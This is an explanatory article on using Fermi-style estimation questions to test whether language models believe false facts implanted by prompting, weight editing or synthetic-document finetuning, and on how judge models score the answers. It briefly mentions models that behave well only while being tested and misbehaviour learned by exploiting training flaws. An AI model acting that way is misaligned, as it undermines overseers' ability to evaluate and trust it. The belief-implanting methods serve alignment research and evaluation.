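# Estimation tasks as indirect tests of what language models take to be true

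## What is an estimation probe?

An estimation probe is a question that asks a language model for a quantity whose value depends on a fact the question leaves out. The model has to supply that fact to reach a number, and a researcher can then check which version of the fact it used. Researchers can use this indirect test of what a model takes to be true alongside asking it directly.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard example. The researchers trained a model on documents that treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, when the normal temperature is 350°F. If asked how hot the oven should be, this model may well reply 450°F, but that could be a stock answer to a familiar question that doesn't affect anything else the model writes. So the researchers also ask it to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, without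 mentioning a temperature.

The temperature still affects the maintenance budget, because the budget has to cover wear and how fast ovens wear out depends partly on how hot they run. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bakery owns four ovens at $15,000 each, and that an oven run at 350°F lasts 15 years. The bakery should then set aside 4 × $15,000 ÷ 15, or $4,000 a year. If running at 450°F cuts an oven's life to 12 years, the same calculation gives $5,000. A model that relies on the false temperature should infer that hotter ovens wear out sooner and increase the budget, while a model that can only recite it will still budget for ovens at 350°F.

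Some probes are much less directly related to the fact. Another false claim in the same study is that financial traders unconsciously place their orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios (proportions taken from a well-known number sequence). One probe for it is the question of how much tuition revenue universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. If traders behaved that way, more students might want such a degree. This link is looser than the one between heat and ovens, and it is harder to predict how far the answer should move.

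### Fermi estimates

Most papers call these questions Fermi estimates, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation of an unknown quantity from a chain of guessed factors, and people usually judge it by whether it has the right order of magnitude. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes Fermi problems as questions that people can only answer approximately, because computing an exact answer is impractical or impossible.

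One of their examples is to estimate how many litres of water a school uses in a week. The solution multiplies 7 days by 18 litres per student per day by 516 students.

7 × 18 × 516 = 65,016 litres

The seven is certain. Solvers have to know, look up or guess the other two factors, and the result reflects the values they use. Someone who thought a student used 30 litres a day would get 108,360.

Factors can also break down further. To estimate how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest, you need the volume of the mountain and the volume of a truck, and each of those is a small Fermi problem. In the bakery budget, the oven temperature is one level down, in the estimate of how long an oven lasts. A problem can usually be split in more than one way. A model could estimate the maintenance budget as a few per cent of a bakery's revenue without using any facts about ovens, and the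 probe would then reveal nothing about what the model takes to be true of cakes.

People who test beliefs use the term "Fermi estimate" loosely, and some of their examples involve hardly any chain of reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, describe the task as asking for a quantity that depends on the fact only through several steps of reasoning. But one of their examples tells a model that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asks roughly how high above sea level Canada's capital is. The model needs only one step, from the capital to its altitude, so the question is close to asking about the fact directly. It seems fair to expect such a question to reveal less than the bakery budget does.

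### Why researchers implant facts

An implanted fact is a claim, usually false, that researchers have deliberately given to a model. Implanted facts are useful for testing mainly because the experimenter knows what the model was given. Suppose an unmodified model uses an oven temperature of 400°F when it estimates the bakery budget. It may have the cake temperature wrong, or it may be allowing for bread, and the researcher has no record to check this against. With an implanted fact, the researcher can compare each response with both the false claim and the true one it was meant to replace. The researcher can also ask the same question of the model as it was before the fact was implanted.

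Researchers also want implanted facts for their own sake. Sutradhar and Roger point out that a model that notices a test might behave well during the test and badly afterwards. One way to avoid this is to make the model believe something false about its situation, such as that it isn't being evaluated. This only helps if the model acts on the claim, and repeating the claim on request doesn't prove that it will. Researchers are therefore interested in what Slocum and colleagues call belief depth, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge when the model uses it, when it is challenged, and in the model's internal states. Estimation probes test the first of these.

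For each claim, Slocum and colleagues write several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. The description for the cake claim, for example, adds more bad advice, including frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. They do this partly to make the claim more believable. The description also settles questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model given only the one-sentence claim would have to make something up, and no one could judge whether its estimate fit the false world.

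### Three ways to implant a fact

Prompting puts the claim into the text that the model reads before it answers, without changing the model itself. Slocum and colleagues had another language model write 20 system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best for each fact. They also tried pasting in the whole description of the false world. A third variant filled the prompt with 20 sample exchanges, eight with answers in line with the false fact and twelve with true answers on unrelated subjects. Prompting takes little effort and is easy to undo. But it is a weaker test of belief because the claim stays in view while the model works, so the model could be answering in line with the claim without taking it to be true.

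Mechanistic editing changes a stored fact by altering selected weights, the numbers inside the model that training has set. Slocum and colleagues used a method called AlphaEdit, in which each edit specifies a subject, an old object and a new object, for example "the best temperature for baking a cake", "350°F" and "450°F". The method first searches for a layer of the network that holds the old association, then calculates a change to that layer's weights that makes the subject lead to the new object. To protect the rest of what the model knows, it restricts the change to directions that play no part when the model processes a large sample of Wikipedia text. The method suits simple swaps, such as replacing Paris with Rome as the capital of France. A story of several paragraphs is harder to edit because the researchers have to cut it into dozens of short claims that each make sense alone. "The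 amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit, but it doesn't identify the amendment.

Synthetic document finetuning also changes the weights, by training the model further on documents that support the false claim. A language model invents types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), proposes particular documents of each type, writes them, and revises them after a round of criticism. The researchers then train the target model to predict what comes next in this text, as developers do with web pages. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each fact, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used the same quantity, and its five facts also included false tips for baking cakes.

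Training on so much text about one subject may lead the model to bring it up where it is barely relevant. This tendency, called salience, complicates an estimation probe, because a model that mentions cake temperatures in every answer has not shown that it reasons with them. Slocum and colleagues therefore mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document and did not train the model to predict the marker. This was meant to tie the habit of talking about cakes to the marker while the model still absorbed the content.

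Finetuning normally takes a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by combining finetuning with prompting. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact inside a tag. They hoped the finished model would treat any new claim in that tag as something it already knew.

### How plausible the fact is

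A model should be easier to convince of a false golf story than of false arithmetic. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false facts into four classes that roughly track how hard each fact is to implant, and Sutradhar and Roger use the same classes for a bank of about ten thousand. The model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ends, separates two of the classes.

| Class | What stands in the way | Example from Slocum and colleagues | Example from Sutradhar and Roger |
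|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Nothing in the training data contradicts it | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never put it into effect | In March 2026 the physics laboratory CERN announced a new fundamental force |
| Event before the cutoff | The training data records what really happened | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf league | CERN announced the Higgs boson in 2012 with a mass of 122.5 GeV/c², which is too low |
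| Subtle technical falsehood | Specialist knowledge | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Newton first wrote his second law as F = ma, in the *Principia* |
| Egregious falsehood | Basic knowledge of the world | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Light travels more slowly than sound in air |

The first class differs from the others in a way that affects scoring. A model was not trained on events after its cutoff, so the false version has no earlier version to replace. The model may even assign the false version a higher probability than the true one without any intervention by the researchers.

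Sorting the claims involves some judgement. The cake claim counts as egregious, along with claims about a honeybee that breaks the sound barrier and a Berlin Wall that Western intelligence made up, although 450°F is an ordinary oven temperature. The frozen butter and the rest of the recipe presumably contribute to that classification. The example that researchers most often use to explain the method belongs to the class that should be hardest to implant.

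### Direct questions

To find out whether an estimate adds any information, researchers need to compare it with the answer to a direct question, which asks about the fact itself. Slocum and colleagues use three forms of direct question.

- An open-ended question leaves the model to answer in its own words. For a false claim about a 2022 vote in Kansas on abortion, they ask whether the amendment passed or failed.
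- A two-option multiple choice sets the true answer beside the false one. For gravity, the model picks between the formula with the square of the distance and the formula with the cube.
- In the third form the model reads both full descriptions, of the true world and of the false one, and reasons about which is more likely to be correct.

The third is probably the hardest test for an implanted fact, because the model has the complete true account in front of it. But all three name the subject, unlike the bakery question, so the model never has to work out for itself that the fact is relevant.

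### The judge model

An estimate may run to a page of headings and calculations, which is harder for a simple program to mark than a single-letter multiple-choice answer. Reading thousands of estimates by hand would take far too long, so researchers use a judge model, a second language model that labels each response. The judge receives the question, the response, and descriptions of the true and false worlds. It then labels the response as fitting the false version, fitting the true version, or ambiguous.

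For the cake claim, an estimate that treats 450°F as the professional standard counts as the false version, and one that says most cakes bake at 350°F counts as the true version. One that discusses the energy use of commercial ovens without giving a temperature is ambiguous. The implanted-fact rate is the share of responses that the judge model assigns to the false version, though studies differ on whether to include ambiguous responses in the total. The rate depends on how well the judge model reads the responses and how strictly its instructions tell it to treat vague answers.

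### Where the probe came from

Fermi problems entered AI research as a test of reasoning. Kalyan and colleagues collected 928 of them from quizzes, olympiads and web pages, and generated about 10,000 simpler ones from templates. Each came with a worked solution and the facts behind it. The problems tested whether a system could break a vague question into parts and reach a sensible number, so a false belief about one of the parts was just another source of error. Kalyan and colleagues noted that the facts and figures in their own solutions reflected the life experience of the people who wrote them, and so were not always accurate. A belief test relies on this, using a worked estimate to infer what the person or model that produced it assumed.

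Slocum and colleagues first used estimates this way in October 2025. Earlier researchers who altered facts in models had mostly checked whether the model could recall the new fact or draw simple logical conclusions from it. Slocum and colleagues wanted evidence from tasks less directly tied to the fact, so they built three tests. The first gives the model a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. The second asks about a consequence of the false fact, such as safety rules for heat in commercial kitchens. The third asks for a Fermi estimate. Sutradhar and Roger reused all three tests in November 2026, with eight estimation questions for each of 25 facts.

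## Why should an estimate show what a model takes to be true?

Researchers who use estimation probes rely on a three-step argument about belief that applies to people as much as to language models.

1. What an agent takes to be true is available to its reasoning on many subjects.
2. An estimate needs facts that the question does not supply.
3. So the facts that the agent supplies are ones it relies on.

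If a model in the bakery example budgets for ovens at 450°F, steps 2 and 3 are enough to infer that it relies on the false temperature. If it budgets for 350°F, researchers also need step 1 to infer that it is only reciting the claim, because ignoring the claim is evidence against belief only if a model that believed the claim would have used it in the budget.

### Do beliefs feed into reasoning on many subjects?

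Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, distinguished beliefs from other mental states that carry information and help to produce beliefs. One of his examples is grammar. Competent speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, perhaps because they store the rules of their language. A linguist who has worked out one of those rules also believes it. If the linguist and an ordinary speaker are both told that the rule's truth would mean Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken, the linguist will probably conclude that he is. The ordinary speaker won't, even if they store the same rule, because the stored rule helps them understand and judge sentences and does very little else.

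Stich describes beliefs as inferentially integrated, or "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. The speaker's grammar rule is largely isolated by comparison, but it has some links to beliefs, so the difference is one of degree. A single estimate therefore can't show whether an implanted fact is more like a belief or more like the grammar rule. If a model used 450°F only when writing about cakes, the fact would resemble the grammar rule. It would look more like a belief if it also affected estimates of oven wear, electricity bills and burns among kitchen staff.

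Another mark of belief, for Stich, is that people can normally report what they believe when asked. Direct questions test for this, while estimation probes test for integration. In ordinary adults the two go together, so we rarely have to choose between them when we talk about belief, but a model may have one without the other. Stich was reluctant to count a state as a belief if its owner could never report it, so it would also be doubtful that a model believed a fact that affected its estimates but never its direct answers.

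He also grants that people do not draw every inference they could. A chess player can know all the rules and still overlook that a move allows an easy checkmate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes this example as a problem of access, not ignorance. Similarly, a model could take 450°F to be the normal temperature without using it when budgeting for ovens.

When a person's words and behaviour conflict, some philosophers use inferential integration to decide which of them reflects the real belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that this doesn't work, because the state behind the words and the state behind the behaviour are both imperfectly integrated. If so, a model's 450°F and its 350°F might be equally good candidates for what it believes.

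### Does belief need something inside the model?

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's interpretive view, an agent has a belief if treating it as having that belief is a good way to predict what it does. People predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and on Dennett's view, having beliefs is mostly a matter of being predictable in this way. A model's estimate and its direct answer are then both part of the pattern of behaviour that the belief consists in, rather than clues to a hidden state. If the two disagree, the pattern is mixed, and there may be no further fact about what the model really believes. Slocum and colleagues cite Dennett among the philosophers behind their idea of belief depth.

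*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for counting a pattern in a model's internal activity as a representation of belief.

- **Accuracy:** the representation should mostly match the facts on subjects where the model ought to be well informed.
- **Coherence:** it should treat related claims consistently, so that it doesn't mark both a claim and its negation as true.
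- **Uniformity:** it should mark truth in the same way across subjects, in geography as in cookery.
- **Use:** the model should draw on it when producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein don't think accuracy or coherence is enough on its own to identify a belief. They expect many structures inside a language model to be roughly coherent, including some that have nothing to do with belief. Estimation probes bear mainly on use, and a wide enough set of them bears on something like uniformity. But these probes test the model from outside, so an estimate that assumes 450°F shows only that something in the model produced that figure. It doesn't show which internal state did, or whether the same state produces the direct answer. Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that many accounts of belief need no internal representation at all, so how strongly an estimate supports attributing a belief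 may depend on the account.

### Could both answers be sincere?

The main objection to step 1 is that information can be available for one purpose but not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, illustrate this with two phone books that contain the same entries, one sorted by name and the other by number. Only the book sorted by number lets you quickly find out whose number is 545-3899.

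What a person recalls can also depend on the question. Elga and Rayo describe a man called Jack who can't say who lives in apartment 23-H when asked. But if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the neighbour in 23-H. If we said simply that Jack does or doesn't believe that Ogden lives there, we would wrongly predict that he does equally well on both questions.

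A person can have contrary information available for different purposes. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men from line-ups, then just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Calling her unsure would wrongly predict that she hesitates. Calling her confused would be right, but it wouldn't distinguish her from a witness who picked beardless men and described a bearded one. Elga and Rayo propose using an access table, which lists the information available to someone in each kind of situation. An invented table for the cake model might look like this.

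| Situation | Cake temperature available to the model |
|---|---|
| Someone asks how hot the oven should be | 450°F |
| The model writes a recipe | 450°F |
| The model estimates how long a bakery's ovens last | 350°F |

A model like this would hold the claim it gives as its direct answer, and that answer could be as sincere as the witness's sketch. Slocum and colleagues saw a disagreement of this general kind. They trained a model on the inverse cube law of gravity, and it used the law to solve physics problems but could pick it out as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

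Fragmentation is less of a problem when we infer that a model relies on a fact because it used that fact. An estimate that assumes 450°F still shows that the false temperature is available for that sort of estimate. It doesn't show that the model believes it, and Elga and Rayo deny that access in one row of the table is enough for belief. As a rough guide, they suggest ascribing a belief to someone when the table predicts enough of what people would expect from a believer, but they give no figure for how much is enough.

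They also warn against making the rows too narrow. If every question has its own row, the table lists everything the agent does without explaining any of it. A researcher who finds 450°F in some budgets and 350°F in others should therefore look for what distinguishes the two groups, such as whether the question is about cooking or engineering. Otherwise, the researcher could explain away any result as fragmentation.

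### The warehouse fire

Psychologists have found a similar gap between direct answers and inferences in people. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a series of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Two groups read in message 5 that a closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and later read a correction saying that the closet had been empty. The correction was message 6 for one group and message 12 for the other. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty and never read about paint or gas.

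The students wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inferences, such as why the fire was so intense. Two final questions tested whether they had noticed a correction. Everyone in the late-correction group recalled it, as did 90.9% of the immediate-correction group. Even so, their inferences were often consistent with the closet having been full of paint and gas.

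| Average per student | Late correction | Immediate correction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences that fit carelessly stored paint and gas | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Other reasonable inferences, such as burning stationery | 3.3 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Mentions of paint or gas without the correction | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The pattern was the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the students who had forgotten the correction. An immediate correction worked no better than a late one, which suggests that students kept using the retracted claim to draw new conclusions, not only that they failed to undo earlier ones. In their fuller article, *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert again found that the timing made no difference, and also found that the retracted claim had less influence when readers received another explanation to replace it.

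The effect may be smaller than the early experiments suggested. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the fire experiment online with 44 French-speaking participants. For each of six inference questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. People who had read the retracted claim gave an average of 21.7 of their 60 points to answers based on it, compared with 15.8 in the control group, although the two groups remembered the text about equally well. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (margin of error 0.08 to 1.29), compared with 1.52 in one of the 1994 experiments.

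Laurent and colleagues also discuss an earlier attempt by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) that found no difference between the groups. In that version, even the control group read that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas had been empty. Perhaps the mention alone was enough to make people include paint and gas in their answers.

A model, like a person, may answer a direct question correctly but not use that answer when reasoning, so it makes sense to test direct answers and reasoning separately. The control group also produced 1.3 inferences of the "paint and gas" kind without ever reading about paint or gas, so researchers need to know how often an unmodified model gives answers that fit the false fact.

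The explanation for the human result applies less well to language models. In the story, an empty closet leaves the explosions and toxic fumes unexplained, so readers have a reason to go back to the gas cylinders as the cause. A bakery budget has no such gap, since the model already has an ordinary oven temperature to use. Johnson and Seifert's students gave the corrected version when asked directly but reasoned with the false one. With implanted facts, researchers worry about the reverse, that a model will state the false version and reason with the true one.

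### Where do the missing facts come from?

Step 2, that an estimate needs facts from outside the question, holds as long as the researcher doesn't put the answer in the prompt. But an agent can supply a fact it never held before by working it out from what it already knew or believed. *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation* (Brown and Siegler, 1991) gives the example of an American student who has to estimate the population of Malaysia. The student may have no figure in memory, but may recall that Japan has about 120 million people and believe that Malaysia has fewer. Having heard little about Malaysia, the student may guess that it has a good deal fewer.

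This makes it harder to interpret estimates that involve a model's ordinary knowledge. A model that assumes each student at a school uses 18 litres of water a day may have made up that figure while working on the estimate. Implanted facts mostly avoid this problem, since a model is unlikely to guess 450°F for cakes.

Brown and Siegler also tested how learning a few facts changes people's estimates. They asked 24 students to estimate the populations of 99 countries. The students then completed four rounds of study and testing on the true populations of 24 of those countries, and estimated all 99 again. For the 75 countries they had not studied, their typical error (the median for each student, averaged over the group) fell from 20.9 million to 10.9 million.

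But the students' ranking of the countries barely improved. The correlation between the estimated order and the true order rose from 0.40 to 0.43, which could easily be chance. They still gave higher estimates for countries they knew more about. They had apparently learned how large national populations tend to be, but little about which countries were larger than others.

In a further experiment, Brown and Siegler chose facts that either fit or contradicted a belief common among their students, that European countries are large and Asian ones small. Facts that contradicted the belief improved the ranking, and facts that confirmed it made the ranking worse. *Metrics and Mappings* (Brown and Siegler, 1993) built these two kinds of knowledge into a general account of estimation. Metric knowledge is about how the values are distributed, such as their usual range, and mapping knowledge is about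 how individual items compare with one another.

The populations experiment supports step 1, since facts about 24 countries affected what people concluded about 75 others. But populations are much more closely related to each other than cakes are to maintenance budgets, and the students had just spent part of an hour on populations, so they would almost certainly have noticed that the facts were relevant. The facts were also true, so the experiment doesn't show how widely a false fact would affect other conclusions when it conflicts with a true one.

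The students' estimates changed a great deal while their view of how countries compare changed little, which also gives researchers a reason to be careful with models. Documents about hot cakes might similarly contain many large sums of money spent by bakeries. A model trained on them could raise its maintenance budget because it had learned that bakeries spend a lot, regardless of what it had learned about oven temperature.

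Estimates can still reveal how someone represents a subject if the experimenter carefully chooses which facts to teach them. Friedman and Brown asked people to estimate the latitudes and longitudes of cities, taught them the true locations of a few well-chosen cities, and used the changes in their other estimates to study how they represented geography. Researchers do something similar when they implant a fact in a model and look for its effects.

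### Using a fact without believing it

Step 3 goes from supplying a fact to relying on it. Researchers often want to also conclude that the model takes the fact to be true. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued similarly about perception. He thought that the brain infers where objects are from signals at the retina, and that there is some reason to say perceivers believe these signals, because they use them as people use beliefs in inference. Stich agreed that such processes may well be inferences but rejected the conclusion, because he thought inference could also draw on states that are not beliefs.

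Stich gives the example of experiments in which the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive but couldn't say why. Their minds had presumably registered the pupil size, and this affected their judgement, but Stich resists saying that they believed the pupils were larger. Training could likewise leave a model with something that changes its estimates but isn't a belief.

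People also reason from claims they know are false. A physics student who is told to ignore air resistance will do so throughout a calculation and still expect a feather to fall slowly. A question about bakery maintenance contains no such instruction, so someone who uses 450°F to answer it normally believes that figure is right. A false claim in a model's prompt is closer to such an instruction, and even a finetuned model might have learned to write as if it were in the world its training documents describe. Researchers try to detect this by challenging the model, and Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models would often use a false fact in a task and then abandon it when challenged.

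Suppose, however, that a model kept up the pretence in every estimate and under every challenge. On Dennett's view, it would be hard to say how this differed from belief, because treating the model as a believer would predict everything it did. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements allow for a difference, since the model might still represent the claim as false internally while producing text that fits it. To rule that out, a researcher would have to examine the model's internal representations as well as its estimates.

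## How are estimation probes written and scored?

Slocum et al. and Sutradhar and Roger use much the same procedure to get from a false claim to an implanted-fact rate. These are the steps for the cake claim.

1. Write two descriptions of the world, one in which professionals bake cakes at 450°F and one in which they bake them at 350°F.
2. Write questions about quantities that should differ between the two worlds, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the temperature.
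3. Put each question to the model and keep everything it writes.
4. Give a judge model the question, the response and both descriptions, and have it label the response as fitting the false version, fitting the true version, or ambiguous.
5. Divide the number of false-version labels by the number of responses that count.

Sutradhar and Roger ask each model eight estimation questions for each of 25 facts, which gives 200 fact-question pairs per model. They sample answers with some randomness in the choice of words, so a model could use the false fact in one attempt at a question and not in the next.

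The judge's label depends on the reasoning, not the final number. In a summary of their paper, Slocum and colleagues describe their rate as the share of responses in which the estimate and its reasoning fit the implanted fact better than the original one. But they don't tell the judge what budget to expect under either fact, so it has nothing to compare the total with.

In the invented bakery example, four $15,000 ovens cost $4,000 a year if they last 15 years and $5,000 a year if they last 12. If a model budgets $5,000 because it assumes hotter ovens, but writes only that ovens last 12 years, the judge should label the response ambiguous. Another model might write that the ovens run at 450°F but still assume they last 15 years and arrive at $4,000. The judge should label that response as the false version, even though $4,000 is the total for ovens at 350°F.

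### What the judge accepts as evidence

Slocum and colleagues tell their Fermi judge which description is false and ask it to choose a version only on specific evidence. A response counts as the false version only if it treats one of the false description's own details as real, such as 450°F or a quarter of a cup of vanilla. It counts as the true version only if it states a detail such as 350°F, butter at room temperature, or one to two teaspoons of vanilla. A response with neither kind of detail is ambiguous. If a response mixes the two, the judge classifies it by its most important parts.

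They also list weaker signs that the judge should ignore: accepting an odd premise in the question, making a reasonable professional assumption, and leaning generally toward the false claim. A budget that says commercial ovens run hot and wear out quickly is therefore ambiguous. This addresses a concern from Brown and Siegler's population experiments, that documents about hot cakes might only teach a model that bakeries spend a lot of money. A bigger budget alone doesn't count as evidence that the model believes the false claim. However, the judge misses any model that uses the false temperature without writing it down.

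However, the judge's instructions don't require the detail to affect the calculation. Suppose a model remarks that professionals bake at 450°F and then sets the maintenance budget at 3% of revenue. The judge could reasonably label this as the false version, because the response states the false temperature as fact. Slocum and colleagues found that, even after they took steps to reduce salience, their finetuned models still mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the unmodified model did. Some false-version labels may therefore reflect a tendency to mention the fact.

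For their causal-implication questions, which ask about a consequence of the false fact, the same researchers use nearly the opposite rule. If a response is consistent with the true version and doesn't mention the false one, the judge counts it as the true version. The researchers reason that a model that has never encountered a surprising false event won't mention it. That is sensible for an unmodified model, but a model that holds the false fact may also leave it out because it didn't recall the fact or didn't need it to answer. The rule then counts the omission as evidence that the model holds the true version.

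Sutradhar and Roger show their judge the two descriptions without revealing which is false. This should make the judge less likely to favor the result the researchers expect. Withholding this probably makes little difference for the cake claim, since any capable judge could identify the false description anyway. It could matter more for an obscure golf story or an event after the judge's knowledge cutoff.

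| Judge | Knows which version is false? | Label for a response that mentions neither version | Ambiguous responses in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi estimates, Slocum and colleagues | Yes | Ambiguous | Left out |
| Causal implications, Slocum and colleagues | Yes | True version | Left out, but rare by design |
| All three tests of use, Sutradhar and Roger | No | Probably ambiguous | Kept in |

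The last row includes "probably" because Sutradhar and Roger took their definition of "ambiguous" from the prompt that Slocum and colleagues wrote for open-ended direct questions, not from the Fermi prompt. The definition covers responses that are vague or could fit either version, but has no explicit rule about silence. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses nearly the same prompt. That paper studies whether synthetic document finetuning can protect against misbehaviour that models learn from exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

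Two parts of this borrowed definition fit estimates badly. The first counts a response as ambiguous if it contradicts key facts from either description. Read literally, that covers every clear response, because an answer that fits the true description, such as 350°F, contradicts the false one, and vice versa. Judges presumably apply the rule as the researchers intended. The second counts a response as ambiguous if it contains invented details that match neither description. Sutradhar and Roger note that their trained models invent supporting details for the false fact, so a judge might set aside as ambiguous some of the responses that rely most heavily on that fact.

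Unlike Slocum and colleagues, they also count a response as a failure if it uses the false fact but names the prompt as its source, for example by writing "the provided facts say". Their headline rate is therefore the share of responses that use the fact and present it as the model's own knowledge. They separately plot the responses that use the fact but cite the prompt, so readers can calculate the share that use the fact whether or not they cite the prompt.

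### What to do with ambiguous responses

Suppose the judge labels 30 of a model's 100 responses as the false version, 10 as the true version and 60 as ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues skip the ambiguous ones.

30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75%

Sutradhar and Roger divide by all the responses.

30 ÷ (30 + 10 + 60) = 30%

Both figures are correct, but they are shares of different totals. The model used the false version in 75% of the responses that revealed a version, which is 30% of all responses. Some of the ambiguous responses may also have relied on the false temperature without stating it, so the full share that relied on it could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

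Leaving out ambiguous responses can make very different models look the same. A second model with 6 false-version labels, 2 true-version labels and 92 ambiguous ones also scores 75%, but that score is based on only eight responses, and the model almost never used the false fact in its estimates. With the ambiguous responses included, it scores 6%. Sutradhar and Roger say they count every response to make this kind of comparison, because all their models then have the same denominator.

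Keeping ambiguous responses in the total can also mislead readers. If a question is only loosely connected to the fact, most responses will be ambiguous whatever the model takes to be true. The rate will then be low because of the question, but a reader may attribute it to the model.

The choice also affects comparisons within a single study. Suppose none of the 60 ambiguous responses in the example mentioned temperature. The causal judge would label them as the true version, giving a rate of 30%, while the Fermi judge would exclude them, giving a rate of 75%. Slocum and colleagues plot causal and Fermi rates side by side, so a model could appear to use a fact more in estimates than in causal questions only because the judges treat such responses differently.

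Refusals raise a similar problem for direct questions. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the knowledge cutoff, the finetuned model declined to answer 20% of the time and the unmodified model 50% of the time. They report rates only for the answers they got, so their comparison covers 80% of the finetuned model's responses and half of the unmodified model's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also discards ambiguous answers to its open-ended questions.

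### Three estimates of the same tuition revenue

Slocum and colleagues published three full responses to the question about graduate programmes that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. They had used finetuning, prompting or mechanistic editing to give each model the claim that traders unconsciously follow Fibonacci ratios. All three models multiplied the number of programmes by the number of students in each and by the yearly tuition.

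| | Finetuned | Prompted | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 14 | 23 | 17 |
| Students per programme | 68 | 20 | 25 |
| Tuition per student | $64,350 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Final estimate | $66.0 million | $23.0 million | $23.4 million |
| Mentions the Fibonacci effect | Repeatedly | Once | Never |

The finetuned model also reduced its total to account for students who drop out and added $12.7 million of research income, which wasn't part of the question. The prompted and edited models' totals differ by less than 2%, so only the text of their responses suggests that they rely on different facts. The prompted model's response assumes that about 15 universities have introduced or expanded such programmes, partly because of growing interest in "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", the made-up effect. The edited model's response attributes demand to employers and to the popularity of data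 science, and Slocum and colleagues mark it as not using the implanted fact.

The finetuned model's text is the clearest of the three. It cites an invented brain-imaging study and an invented hedge fund, both from the false description, as reasons why demand has grown. Its $66 million estimate is high mainly because it assumes 68 students per programme. It assumes fewer programmes than the other two, although growth in demand might be expected to mean more. The false fact appears in the model's explanation of demand, but the response doesn't show that the fact produced the estimate.

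The score for the edited model's response also depends on the judge's instructions. The response doesn't mention Fibonacci ratios, so it is ambiguous under the Fermi rule but counts as the true version under the causal rule.

For the claim that traders follow Fibonacci ratios, responses may almost never get the true-version label. An estimate of a bakery's costs can easily mention 350°F, but nobody estimating tuition revenue has a reason to say that traders don't follow Fibonacci ratios. Nearly every response will then either mention the false effect or be ambiguous. If five responses out of 100 mention it and none denies it, the false-version rate is 100% after the ambiguous responses are excluded. Researchers should therefore check, before running a question, that a model could plausibly state either version while answering it.

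### Faults in the questions

The tuition question rightly avoids mentioning trading or Fibonacci, and its request for a breakdown gives the model room to state its assumptions. But it also asks what has driven demand "since 2018", the year a researcher discovered the effect in the false description, so it gives a small reminder to a model that has seen that description.

Sutradhar and Roger's question about the elevation of Canada's capital is easier to score than the bakery budget. The false version puts the capital in the Himalayas, so the true and false versions give very different answers that a judge can easily tell apart. But it is close to a direct question, while the bakery budget takes several steps and gives the model several chances to leave out the temperature.

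The further a question is from the fact, the more we learn when the model uses the fact correctly, but the easier it is for the model to answer without stating either version of the fact. A researcher who discards every question that produces many ambiguous responses will gradually end up with direct questions. It would be better to keep the distant question and ask for more detail, such as the operating conditions the model assumed for each piece of equipment.

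Some published questions have more serious faults. Sutradhar and Roger print three Fermi responses, drawn at random from those that the judge accepted as using the false fact without citing the prompt. In one, the prompt contains the false claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The question is how many years passed between Facebook's founding and Python's invention, "based on this account". The only account is the one in the prompt, so the question amounts to an instruction to use it. The model subtracts 2004 from 2015 and answers 11. Its written reasoning includes "as per the given account", which looks like the kind of citation that should have made the response fail.

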